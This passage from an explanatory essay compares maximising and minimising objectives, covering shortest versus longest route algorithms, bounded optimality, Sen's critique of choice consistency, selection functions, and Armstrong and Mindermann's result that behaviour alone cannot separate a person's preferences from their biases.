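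Recent research on the two problems also looks very different. On a map with n towns and m roads, a good version of Dijkstra's algorithm takes time proportional to at most m + n log n. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (2025) gave the first method to beat this on one-way maps with few roads per town, taking time proportional to m(log n)^(2/3). Dijkstra's algorithm sorts the towns by distance as it runs, and the new method saves time by avoiding this. For two-way roads, *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) improved on a 2023 method by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the number of towns.

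Researchers still struggle to find even moderately good answers to the longest-route problem. *Approximating Long Cycle Above Dirac's Guarantee* (2023) cites a proof that no fast method can guarantee a route even a hundredth as long as the longest, or any other fixed fraction, unless NP-hard problems like this one can be solved quickly.

The longest route is even harder to approximate when roads are one-way. *Paired approximation problems and incompatible inapproximabilities* (2009) reports that, under the same assumption, no fast method can guarantee a route within a factor of n^0.99 of the longest. If all roads have length 1, driving down any single road already comes within a factor of n, so a fast method can guarantee little improvement on that.

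Another pair of problems involves dividing the towns into two groups. A *minimum cut* has as few roads as possible running between the groups, and a *maximum cut* has as many as possible. On the four-town map, putting T on its own cuts one road, the minimum, while putting A on its own cuts three, the maximum. Fast methods find minimum cuts on any map, but finding maximum cuts is NP-hard.

Here the hard problem, finding a maximum cut, is easier to approximate. If we toss a coin to put each town in one of two groups, each road has a 50% chance of joining different groups, so on average we cut half of all the roads, which is at least half the maximum. The best known fast method guarantees about 88% of the maximum on average. If no roads cross except at towns, a fast method finds the exact maximum. If some roads may count as negative, finding a minimum cut becomes as hard as finding a maximum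 one.

### Rationality for machines that take time to compute

Expected utility theory treats an agent and its opposite alike, but it also ignores the computation needed to work out what to do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can do every relevant computation, and that this is unrealistic for planning problems too hard to solve in practice. If agents had unlimited computation, the longest route would be no harder to find than the shortest.

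Herbert Simon had objected to similar assumptions in economics. He wanted a kind of rationality that suits the information and computing power people actually have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. In artificial intelligence, Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes four standards of rationality. Suppose a car's computer has one second to choose a route before the car reaches a junction.

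A *perfectly rational* agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. The computer would have to give the best route with no delay. Computation takes time, so no real agent can meet this standard except in trivial environments.

A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started. The computer could meet this standard by listing every route and picking the best, even if the car passed the junction long before the computer finished. Russell and Subramanian note that a chess program of this kind may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the way of a car, where a decision isn't much use if it takes more than a few seconds.

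*Metalevel rationality* means choosing the best combination of computations and action. The computer would work out which calculations are worth doing in its one second and then do only those. But working this out also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

*Bounded optimality* avoids this regress by judging whole programs. In symbols, a program l\* is bounded-optimal if

l\* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

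Here M is the machine and E is a class of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average utility when M runs the program l in those environments. The utility function is an outside standard, like Russell and Norvig's performance measure. The formula for perfect rationality is similar, but it maximises over every possible behaviour, including behaviours that no program on M could produce.

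Since a real machine has finite memory, it can run only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must do best. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits. It has roughly 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, and at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) explains that he wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution.

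Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that bounded optimality is often hard to attain. Their own list of four standards replaces metalevel rationality with Simon's bounded rationality, in which an agent accepts the first option that is good enough. Long routes are still hard to find if the agent's threshold is high, because deciding whether a map has a route of at least a given length is also NP-hard.

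### The best program for each objective

The bounded-optimal program depends on the machine. Russell and Subramanian describe three decision rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 6 seconds, the best program uses the 5-second rule. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second rule finishes in 3.5 seconds and is the best choice.

The difference in difficulty also depends on the environments. If the car is only ever given the four-town map, the best program for short routes prints "S–A–T" and the best program for long routes prints "S–B–A–T". Neither program searches, so the difference disappears. Russell and Subramanian deliberately judge an agent by what it does, whether or not it thinks, though some people would hesitate to call either program rational.

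Now suppose that the car will meet many different maps, each with thousands of towns. Let f be the length of the route. One program should make f small and the other should make −f small, and both lose heavily if they return an invalid route or miss the deadline. (If a programmer reversed that penalty as well, the second program could do best by returning nothing.)

A program for short routes can use Dijkstra's algorithm or something faster, and return the shortest route every time. The best program for long routes would probably look very different. Stern and colleagues adapt a standard search method by giving it an estimate, never too low, of how much longer each partial route could become. If the best route so far is 70 km and a partial route can't grow beyond 65 km, the program can drop the partial route. It must keep searching after it first reaches T, because a longer route may still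 turn up. When time runs out, the program may have to return a route without proof that it is the longest.

Both programs can be bounded-optimal, even though the one for short routes always finds the shortest route and the one for long routes often misses the longest. However, NP-hardness describes the worst cases as maps grow, while bounded optimality depends on average results on a particular machine. If most of the maps were easy, the program for long routes might do nearly as well as the program for short ones.

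Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which is closer to the usual theory of algorithms. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, its worst results would be at least as good as any other program's in all sufficiently complex environments. For problems where a program has to give a correct answer quickly, they show that this means having the best possible growth in running time. By this standard, the 2025 result implies that Dijkstra's algorithm isn't optimal even for finding shortest distances, at least on one-way maps.

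### Difficulty or rationality

An obvious reply is that all this concerns how hard a problem is, not how rational anyone is. A mountaineer who fails to climb a difficult peak isn't less rational than one who walks up a hill. Likewise, a program that looks for long routes shouldn't count as less rational just because nobody can find them quickly.

The reply seems right about objectives. Bounded optimality supports it, since both programs can meet that standard even though one of them often misses its target. Wanting a long route is not irrational just because the search is hard.

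The reply is less convincing about procedures. Dijkstra's algorithm always finds the shortest route, but if we reverse only its comparisons to look for the longest, it fails on a map with four towns. Settling a town early is sound when we want the shortest route but not when we want the longest, so we can't tell whether it is a good step without knowing the objective. This problem didn't show up in the investment program because finding the smallest number in a list is exactly as easy as finding the largest.

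Someone who thinks that rationality belongs to the procedure alone could point to a program that lists every route, measures them all, and returns either the shortest or the longest. This program is calculatively rational for both objectives, and changing one sign switches between them. But with 20 towns that all have roads to each other, a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 200 days, while Dijkstra's algorithm would find the shortest route almost at once. It would be foolish for someone who needs a short route quickly to use the program that checks every route.

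## A guest who never takes the largest slice

We could judge the route-finding programs because we knew which route each one was looking for. Often we see only what someone chooses and have to guess what they want. If choices alone could show that someone is irrational, we could judge a decision procedure without knowing its objective. Economists have proposed many tests meant to do this.

### Taking options off the menu

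One of the weakest of these tests, *contraction consistency*, requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. If a diner picks the fish from a list of ten dishes, she should still pick it after the kitchen runs out of lamb.

Suppose a plate holds slices of cake of sizes 1, 2 and 3. Someone who always takes the largest slice passes the test, because the largest slice on the plate is also the largest in any smaller selection that includes it. Someone who always takes the smallest passes for the same reason. The test doesn't distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser, and neither do the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

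Suppose a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice. From the full plate, he takes slice 2. If the host removes slice 3 before he chooses, he takes slice 1 even though slice 2 is still there, so he fails the test.

| Slices on the plate | Takes the largest | Takes the smallest | Polite guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

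When a plate holds only two slices, the guest behaves like someone who wants as little cake as possible. No fixed ranking of the three slices explains all his choices, because he takes slice 1 over slice 2 in the first row and slice 2 over slice 1 in the last. There are 24 ways to pick one slice from each of the four plates (2 × 2 × 2 × 3), and only 6 fit a fixed ranking, one for each way of ranking three slices.

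Changing the sign of the sizes doesn't help the guest. His mirror image, who takes the second-smallest slice, also fails, because he takes slice 2 from the full plate but slice 3 when slice 1 is missing. Yet the guest is behaving sensibly, since he wants as much cake as he can get without taking the largest slice. No change of sign repaired the half-reversed game program either, but its failure looked like a fault of procedure.

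### Sen's argument

The economist Amartya Sen used examples like this one in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He argued that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused, and that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, set out his argument in three steps. The guest's choices violate the test if we describe them only by what he eats. Once we learn that he also cares about manners, his choices no longer seem irrational. So whether the violation is evidence of irrationality depends on what we know about his aims.

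A menu can also affect a choice by giving the chooser information. In a 1957 example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer sees steak and fish on a menu and orders fish. The waiter then mentions that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer switches to steak. He takes the snails as a sign of a good restaurant, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak. Sen gives a similar case in which a woman accepts an invitation to coffee from a man she has just met, but goes home when he offers marijuana as an alternative.

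The customer wants a good steak, an aim we can state without mentioning the menu. If he already knew the restaurant was good, he could order steak from either menu and pass the test. The polite guest would fail it even if he knew everything about the cake, because his aim is partly about the other slices.

These examples are convincing evidence that a chooser can fail the test without being irrational. Passing it doesn't prove much either. The investment program with the minus sign always picks the lowest profit, so it passes whether its owner wanted that or typed the minus sign by accident.

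### Describing the slices differently

An obvious reply is that we have described the options badly. Taking slice 2 from the full plate is polite, but when only slices 1 and 2 are left, it means taking the largest slice. If these are different options, the guest never changed his mind about either. Neumann (2007) defends a reply of this kind in *Choosing and Describing*, arguing that the inconsistencies disappear once the descriptions include every feature relevant to the decision.

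We can even describe the guest as a maximiser. Let the value of a slice be its size, minus 10 if it is the largest on the plate. On the full plate the three slices are worth 1, 2 and −7, so he takes slice 2. When only 1 and 2 are left, they are worth 1 and −8, so he takes slice 1. The same formula gives his choices from the other two plates.

Another way to make his choices pass the test, proposed by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, is to first remove the options that politeness forbids. The full plate then offers only 1 and 2, and he takes 2. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that this method assumes the guest never breaks the rule. Someone who hasn't eaten a mango for five years might take the last one from the tray, even though he would leave the last pear. The formula can allow for such exceptions. If the penalty for taking the largest slice is 1.5 instead of 10, the guest still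 takes 2 from the full plate and 1 from a plate of 1 and 2. But from a plate of 1 and 3 he takes 3, because it is still worth 1.5 after the penalty.

Redescription is too permissive because it can make any guest's choices pass the test. Suppose we include the whole plate in the description of each option, so that "slice 2 from a plate of 1, 2 and 3" and "slice 2 from a plate of 1 and 2" are different options. No option then appears on more than one plate, so there is nothing for the test to compare. All 24 patterns pass, including the choices of a guest who rolls dice. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues put it, violating the condition becomes "a logical impossibility".

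So someone has to decide which differences matter. On Neumann's account, a description should include the features that the chooser needs to apply his decision rule. That would include "the largest on the plate" and exclude the day of the week, unless the guest's rule depends on the day. But an observer who applies this standard must already know the guest's rule, which is very close to Sen's point.

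Bhattacharyya and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They develop a general method of redescription, yet they think it reinforces Sen's argument, because a theorist can use it only after learning what the agent cares about. When someone fails the test, either the choices are incoherent or the descriptions leave out something that matters to the chooser. They doubt that an outside observer could ever be certain which.

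Starting with preferences instead of choices doesn't help, because transitivity and the other conditions on preferences also require someone to list the things being ranked. This problem arises even with ordinary goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter.

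Sen seems right that no test can do without assumptions about aims, but choices can still be evidence of what someone is aiming at. The formula with a penalty of 10 has only one adjustable number, and it predicts what the guest will do with a plate of fifty slices. The descriptions that include the whole plate predict nothing about a plate he hasn't seen. If a simple aim explains many choices and keeps predicting new ones, that is reasonable evidence that the chooser has it. If the only aim that fits is a list of everything the person has done, there may well be no coherent aim behind the choices.

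### Agents that need not maximise

We could use a theory that doesn't require agents to maximise anything, instead of describing the guest as a maximiser. The computer scientists Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva developed the mathematics for such a theory, and Jules Hedges and others applied it to many kinds of decisions and games.

In this theory, a *task* is a function that gives the outcome of each option. A *selection function* takes a task and returns the options that the agent finds acceptable. If X is the set of options, R is the set of outcomes and P(X) is the collection of all subsets of X, a selection function has the form

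ε: (X → R) → P(X).

A selection function returns a set because several options may be acceptable, such as two slices that tie for largest. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) pairs it with a *quantifier*, which returns the good outcomes instead of the moves that lead to them. For a maximiser facing slices of sizes 1, 4 and 5, the quantifier returns the number 5 and the selection function returns the slice of that size.

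Maximising, usually written argmax, is one selection function. Minimising is another, and so is *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting anything good enough. The 2023 LessWrong post *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]* lists many more, including a rule that accepts anything better than average and one that picks the same option whatever the task. The table applies some of these rules, and the polite guest's, to three plates.

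| Rule | From 1, 4, 5 | From 4, 5 | From 1, 4 | Contraction consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (argmax) | 5 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Smallest (argmin) | 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| At least 4 (satisficing) | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Always 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Better than average | 4 or 5 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Second-largest | 4 | 4 | 1 | No |

The better-than-average rule fails because removing slice 1 raises the average from about 3.3 to 4.5, so slice 4 falls below it. The rule that always picks 4 passes on these plates, although it ignores size. In the post, such a rule is a way to model things that are hardly agents.

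The theory therefore describes minimisers and satisficers on the same terms as maximisers, but it doesn't rank them or imply that they are equally rational. One commenter on the post questioned how much the theory adds, since a maximiser with a suitable utility function could behave in most of these ways. The polite guest is an example, though the guest's utility function has to take into account the other slices on the plate.

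### A robot that wants paperclips or happy humans

The theory does change where we can put an agent's preferences. *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]* describes a robot that maximises either paperclips or happy humans, but we don't know which. The robot can build a factory, which leads to 1,000 paperclips and 10 happy humans, or a clinic, which leads to 50 paperclips and 90 happy humans.

We can put the preference in the task. The robot then always uses argmax, and its task is a list of numbers, one for each option. If it wants paperclips, the factory gets 1,000 and the clinic gets 50, so it builds the factory. If it wants happy humans, the factory gets 10 and the clinic gets 90, so it builds the clinic. The post calls this the *subjective* account because the task depends on what the robot wants.

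We can instead put the preference in the chooser. The task then contains only the facts about which building leads to which world, so it is the same whatever the robot wants. We don't know whether the robot's selection function picks the world with the most paperclips or the most happy humans. The post calls this the *objective* account.

Let f be the function from buildings to worlds, and let p count the paperclips in a world. On the subjective account, the robot that wants paperclips applies argmax to p∘f, which means "apply f, then p". On the objective account, it applies a selection function ψ to f, where

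ψ(f) = argmax (p∘f).

The two accounts predict the same building every time, so we can't tell which is better by watching the robot. The post gives four reasons for preferring the objective account.

It first argues that the objective account matches the physical situation, with the robot in one part of the model and its surroundings in the other. Two robots could stand in the same room and have different goals. The subjective account describes them as identical choosers with different tasks, which is odd. This is a good reason to prefer the objective account for a robot with built-in goals, but a weaker one for the investment program, which receives its numbers from outside. A robot might also keep its goal in one file and its planning code in another. That division is physical too, and the objective account obscures it by treating both files as one chooser.

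The post also claims that the subjective account, if read too literally, suggests that the world contains utilities for all rational agents to seek, as well as paperclips and people. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because economists often write down utility functions without thinking that utility exists in the environment. A commenter added that values are part of the world in one sense, since they are in the robot's computer.

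The argument from experiments is better. On the objective account, we can learn the task by studying the robot's surroundings, and learn the robot's selection function by putting it in different surroundings and watching what it does. On the subjective account, we can't vary the task freely, because the task includes the robot's preferences, which we don't control.

The experiments would be harder in practice. Even 10 options and 10 possible outcomes give 10 billion tasks, so we would have to guess most of the selection function from a small sample. We would also have to decide when two outcomes are the same. The post takes an outcome to be something like the entire future that the robot can affect, so a future in which the guest took slice 2 and left slice 3 is different from one in which he took slice 2 and left only slice 1. If outcomes are that detailed, hardly any two experiments will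 share one, and the experimenter faces Sen's problem again of choosing which differences to ignore.

The remaining reason is that the objective account doesn't need real numbers. If there are finitely many options and outcomes, a computer can store the task as a finite table, whereas a real number can have infinitely many digits. The commenter who doubted the theory's usefulness called this comparison unfair, and the objection seems correct. With 10 options and 8 possible worlds, a table listing the world each option leads to takes 30 bits, at 3 bits per option. The table is the same size if we replace each world with its place in the robot's ranking, from 1 to 8.

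The post makes a fair case for keeping the preference in the chooser when we study an unfamiliar robot. But doing so makes it harder to ask whether rationality belongs to the procedure or the objective, because the selection function contains both. To separate them, the post defines a utility function relative to a procedure. The paperclip count p is the robot's utility function relative to argmax, because the robot always does what argmax would do with p. By the max–min identity, its utility function relative to argmin is −p. So we can call the robot a maximiser of p or a minimiser of −p. We can't tell from its choices which description is right, though we might be able to tell from its code if the programmer stored the goal separately.

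## One behaviour explained by opposite goals

A robot that maximises the number of paperclips makes the same choices as one that minimises the negative of that number, and it hardly matters how we describe them. With people, the difference can matter a great deal. A woman who always orders tea may like tea, or she may dislike it and be very bad at getting what she likes, and someone who wants to buy her a drink needs to know which is true.

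Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which a computer infers people's preferences from their behaviour. Most of these methods assume that people choose the best option, sometimes with random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the computer has to infer both what they want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

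### Planners and rewards

A *policy*, written π, specifies what a person does in each situation. A *reward function*, R, gives a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the person is after. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it carries all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if together they produce it:

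p(R) = π.

Every planner has a negative, which does with R what the original would do with −R:

−p(R) = p(−R).

If p picks the action with the highest reward, −p picks the action with the lowest. The negative of a fully rational planner is an *anti-rational planner*, which returns the worst policy for any reward function.

Suppose a woman chooses once between tea and coffee, and takes tea. Let R give 1 to tea and −1 to coffee, so that R means she likes tea and −R means she dislikes it. If these are the only two reward functions, there are four possible planners:

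| Planner | What she takes if she likes tea (R) | What she takes if she dislikes tea (−R) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Tea | Coffee |
| Minimiser | Coffee | Tea |
| Always tea | Tea | Tea |
| Always coffee | Coffee | Coffee |

Four of the eight combinations lead her to drink tea. She likes tea in two of them and dislikes it in the other two, so an observer who began by thinking all eight equally likely would still give her a 50% chance of liking tea after watching her drink it.

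Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows her whole policy and can predict what she would do in any situation. Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π, like "always tea" in the table. Her behaviour rules out some planners, such as "always coffee", but no reward functions.

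Researchers already knew of other, milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Some, such as the scale of the rewards, don't affect what the person prefers. Others disappear if we can watch a person who chooses perfectly in enough different environments. The ambiguity about rationality can remain however many environments we use.

This ambiguity can also lead to high *regret*, which is the difference between the best reward available and the reward that someone gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a robot does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. If the robot serves coffee to someone who likes tea, that person gets a reward of −1 instead of 1, so the regret is 2, the largest possible here. The robot can limit the average regret to 1 by tossing a coin to choose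 the drink, but it can't guarantee less.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after similar theorems about search algorithms. They also compare it to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### An agent with three buttons

In a forum post on the same subject, Armstrong describes an agent so simple that we can know its whole algorithm. It presses button 0 every turn until an outsider presses a button marked X, which makes it switch to button 1. Each later press of X makes it switch again.

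Suppose the agent runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the fourth. The agent presses button 0 four times and button 1 six times. Armstrong suggests three things that it might want:

| What the agent wants | What pressing X would be like | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| To press button 0 | Forced brain surgery | 4 |
| To press button 1 | Release from annoying social obligations | 6 |
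| To press 0 before X and 1 after it | A change in which button gives it pleasure | 10 |

The agent is fully rational only if it wants the last of these, but we can't tell from the algorithm whether it does. A reader of the post asked why these three goals are more natural than others, such as pressing any button as often as possible, which would also score 10. The question is fair, and it strengthens Armstrong's point, because we can't answer it from the algorithm either.

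People have something like an X button too, since drugs, manipulation or brain surgery can change what they do. Even if a person always reasoned perfectly, we would still have to decide whether their behaviour after brain surgery showed what they wanted.

### Why simplicity does not settle the sign

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but Einstein's is simpler. The choice makes no practical difference in physics, but it matters when explaining preferences, because a machine that serves people what they want will serve different drinks depending on which explanation it uses.

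Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but tell us nothing useful about the person:

| Planner | Reward function | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
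| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always fails |

By their Lemma 6, all three pairs are compatible with π. The habit planner produces π whatever the reward. In the second pair, the action that π picks is the only one worth 1, so a planner that seeks the highest reward takes it. In the third pair, that action is the only one worth −1, and the planner takes it because it seeks the lowest reward.

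Proposition 7 states that these pairs are among the simplest explanations of any policy. Running the simplest compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If the simplest pair takes a million bits to write down and the extra lines take 500, then each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500 bits.

Proposition 8 concerns the sign. If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), because

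−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A programmer can turn a program for one pair into a program for the other by adding two minus signs. Adding them again restores the original pair, so neither pair can be much simpler than the other. Occam's razor therefore does little to settle whether the woman is good at getting tea or bad at avoiding it.

A small difference in length could still matter, because on a common version of Occam's razor each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. Ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. But which pair needs the extra bits depends on the programming language. The maximiser may be shorter in a language with a command for finding the highest number, and the minimiser may be shorter in one that has only a command for finding the lowest, if programmers write down costs instead of rewards. It would be strange if whether someone likes tea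 depended on the choice of language.

### What the proofs assume, and what is only conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions hold only for what they call a reasonable language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the explanation we think is right and every other explanation takes thousands of symbols. Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because the inventor had built that answer into the language.

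To exclude such cases, they call a language *c-reasonable* if turning any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or reversing both its signs, adds at most c bits. They argue that c should be small in ordinary languages because the steps are simple; finding the largest number in a list, for instance, takes a single loop. But they don't give a value for c, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

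NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, published the reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer thought the no-free-lunch result added little to Everitt's and that the main contribution was the argument about simplicity. The reviewer also wanted an upper limit on the constants, because if they were large, a huge number of other pairs could be as simple as the degenerate ones.

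Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would consider reasonable, with sensible goals and recognisable biases, is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their arguments is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to include details like this, while the habit planner with no goals has no biases to describe. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of study have not produced a simple method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

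Critics have replied that even if the reasonable explanation is complex, so is human behaviour, and the question is whether the behaviour has a shorter description. If the brain combines goals with a flawed planner, the shortest description might do so too. This objection seems right, and it leaves the conjecture with little support. But it doesn't affect Proposition 8, because even if the simplest explanation were the correct one, its negative would be almost as simple.

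Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the explanation that the woman wants to do exactly what she does, because her planner has to run the whole policy ten times to check the rewards for ten drinks. But it doesn't penalise the explanation that she acts from habit, because the habit planner runs the policy only once. We could also require the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, but a woman who acts from habit on some days and wants to do exactly what she does on others might meet that requirement. According to an editor's note on Armstrong's post, however, the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods that machine learning researchers use to favour simple models.

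### The machine with reversed sign bits

A commenter called Veedrac questioned whether a rational agent differs at all from an anti-rational one with the opposite goal. A chess program could give a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and use minimax to look for the highest reward. If both signs were reversed and the program looked for the lowest reward, it would play exactly the same moves, but it would be anti-rational in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms.

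A computer stores the sign of such a number in one bit, normally 0 for positive and 1 for negative. Veedrac imagined running the anti-rational program on a machine with the opposite convention:

| | Ordinary program, ordinary machine | Anti-rational program, reversed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a win | 1 | −1 |
| Sign bit for a win | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a loss | −1 | 1 |
| Sign bit for a loss | 1 | 1 |
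| What the program looks for | The highest reward | The lowest reward |
| What it picks | The win | The win |

The same wires carry the same signals in both machines, so Veedrac asked where the difference could lie if one is rational and the other is anti-rational.

This is a good argument that, for a chess program, (p, R) and (−p, −R) are two descriptions of the same thing. But playing to win still differs from playing to lose. If a programmer reverses only the rewards and the program still searches for the highest number, it will play different moves, whatever the convention for sign bits.

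### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described several stances we can take towards an object. In the *physical stance* we treat it as matter obeying physical laws, which works well for planets. In the *intentional stance* we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a strong game-playing program, whose next move would be very hard to predict from the physics of its circuits.

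Dennett's stance is mainly for prediction, whereas Armstrong's *preference stance* is for finding out what someone wants so that we can help them get it, allowing for them being bad at getting it themselves. He argues that a good stance for one purpose may be a poor one for the other. A superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and conclude that people are always fully rational, and in his view it wouldn't be wrong. The conclusion seems absurd to us because evolution has given us a shared way of understanding each other, which an AI might lack. He compares this to explaining lightning as Thor's anger, which may seem simple to people used to dealing with other people but is much more complex than electromagnetism.

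Veedrac objected that a model can be arbitrary even when the thing it describes is not. A temperature scale can give hotter objects either higher or lower numbers, and both versions are equally simple. (Anders Celsius's own scale gave 0 to boiling water and 100 to freezing water.) There is still a fact about which of two objects is hotter. Likewise, Veedrac argued, a life of pure agony is worse for someone than a happy one, whatever sign we give it.

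Veedrac also suggested that the two signs may not be equally simple in the physical world. A program that looks for the lowest point on a map is about as simple as one that looks for the highest point on the same map with the signs reversed. On a real mountain, a ball rolls down without any program, while climbing takes an engine. If suffering and happiness differ in a similar physical way, a person who is good at avoiding suffering might be much simpler than one who seeks it and always fails.

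In the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong said that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us. He thought it was enough that we have preferences in a subjective sense, which we can partly define using empathy and reflection. Veedrac asked whether he would say the same of an observer that fully understood conscious experience.

The temperature analogy is strong, but it works because heat flows from the hotter object to the colder one, which gives us a test that doesn't depend on the scale. For preferences, the corresponding test would be how things feel. That might settle the matter for a person in agony, but we would still have to assume that people want what feels good, and someone running a marathon may not. Veedrac also admitted having no explanation for why a species couldn't evolve to seek out bad feelings. A chess program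 presumably has no feelings, so Armstrong seems to be right that the sign is a matter of interpretation there.

### Planners that usually succeed

One proposed solution is to assume that planners are more common if they do well with many different reward functions. An animal whose planner always did the worst thing would not live long, whatever it wanted.

We can test this on the woman with the tea. Averaged over R and −R, the maximiser gets 1, the minimiser gets −1, and each habit gets 0. If we weight each planner by e raised to the power of its average reward, the weights are about 2.72 for the maximiser, 0.37 for the minimiser and 1 for each habit. The explanations on which she likes tea have a total weight of 3.72, and those on which she dislikes it have 1.37. The chance that she likes tea is therefore 3.72/5.09, or about 73%, up from 50%.

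This assumption does break the symmetry between the signs, but it favours planners that make no mistakes, so it tends to make people's mistakes look like things they wanted. A man who gets drunk and falls over a chair would seem to have wanted to fall over it. A planner that always takes the highest immediate reward also does very well in single choices like the woman's, so a likely explanation is still that she wants to do exactly what she does.

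### Looking inside

We could also look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is just one of the 990 pairs of cards he could hold, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

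Alice may want to win Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. If she wants the money, she looks at the cards, concludes that she will probably win, and calls. If she wants to lose, she looks at Bob's confidence, concludes that she will probably lose, and calls. Neither Alice is irrational. They both call because their beliefs differ as well as their goals.

Economists often handle such cases by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a strong assumption. If Alice's estimate matched the odds from the cards, she would expect to win, and her call would show that she wanted the money. Conversely, if we already know what a player wants, such as winning the game, we can use their choices to learn about their beliefs.

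If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from a variable called "cards" and call if the chance was above 50%. The other would use a variable called "Bob's behaviour" and call if the chance was below 50%. That would settle the question, provided the variable names mean what they appear to mean.

Suppose we replace all the names in the programs with random strings. We could still see that one program calls when a number is high and the other when a number is low, but not whether each number is Alice's chance of winning or of losing. We could try to recover the labels by testing how the numbers change when we change the cards. Brains don't come with labels, so with a human Alice we would have to infer all of them in some similar way. Extra rules might help, such as requiring that what we label "preferences" change more slowly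 than what we label "beliefs". But Veedrac's machine shows that even a complete map of the wires doesn't determine the sign of a reward unless we have already decided what the signals mean.

### Lewis's principle of charity

The philosopher David Lewis discussed a similar problem in the 1970s. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants. One of his principles, the *principle of charity*, is to interpret Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to, given the life he has lived. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

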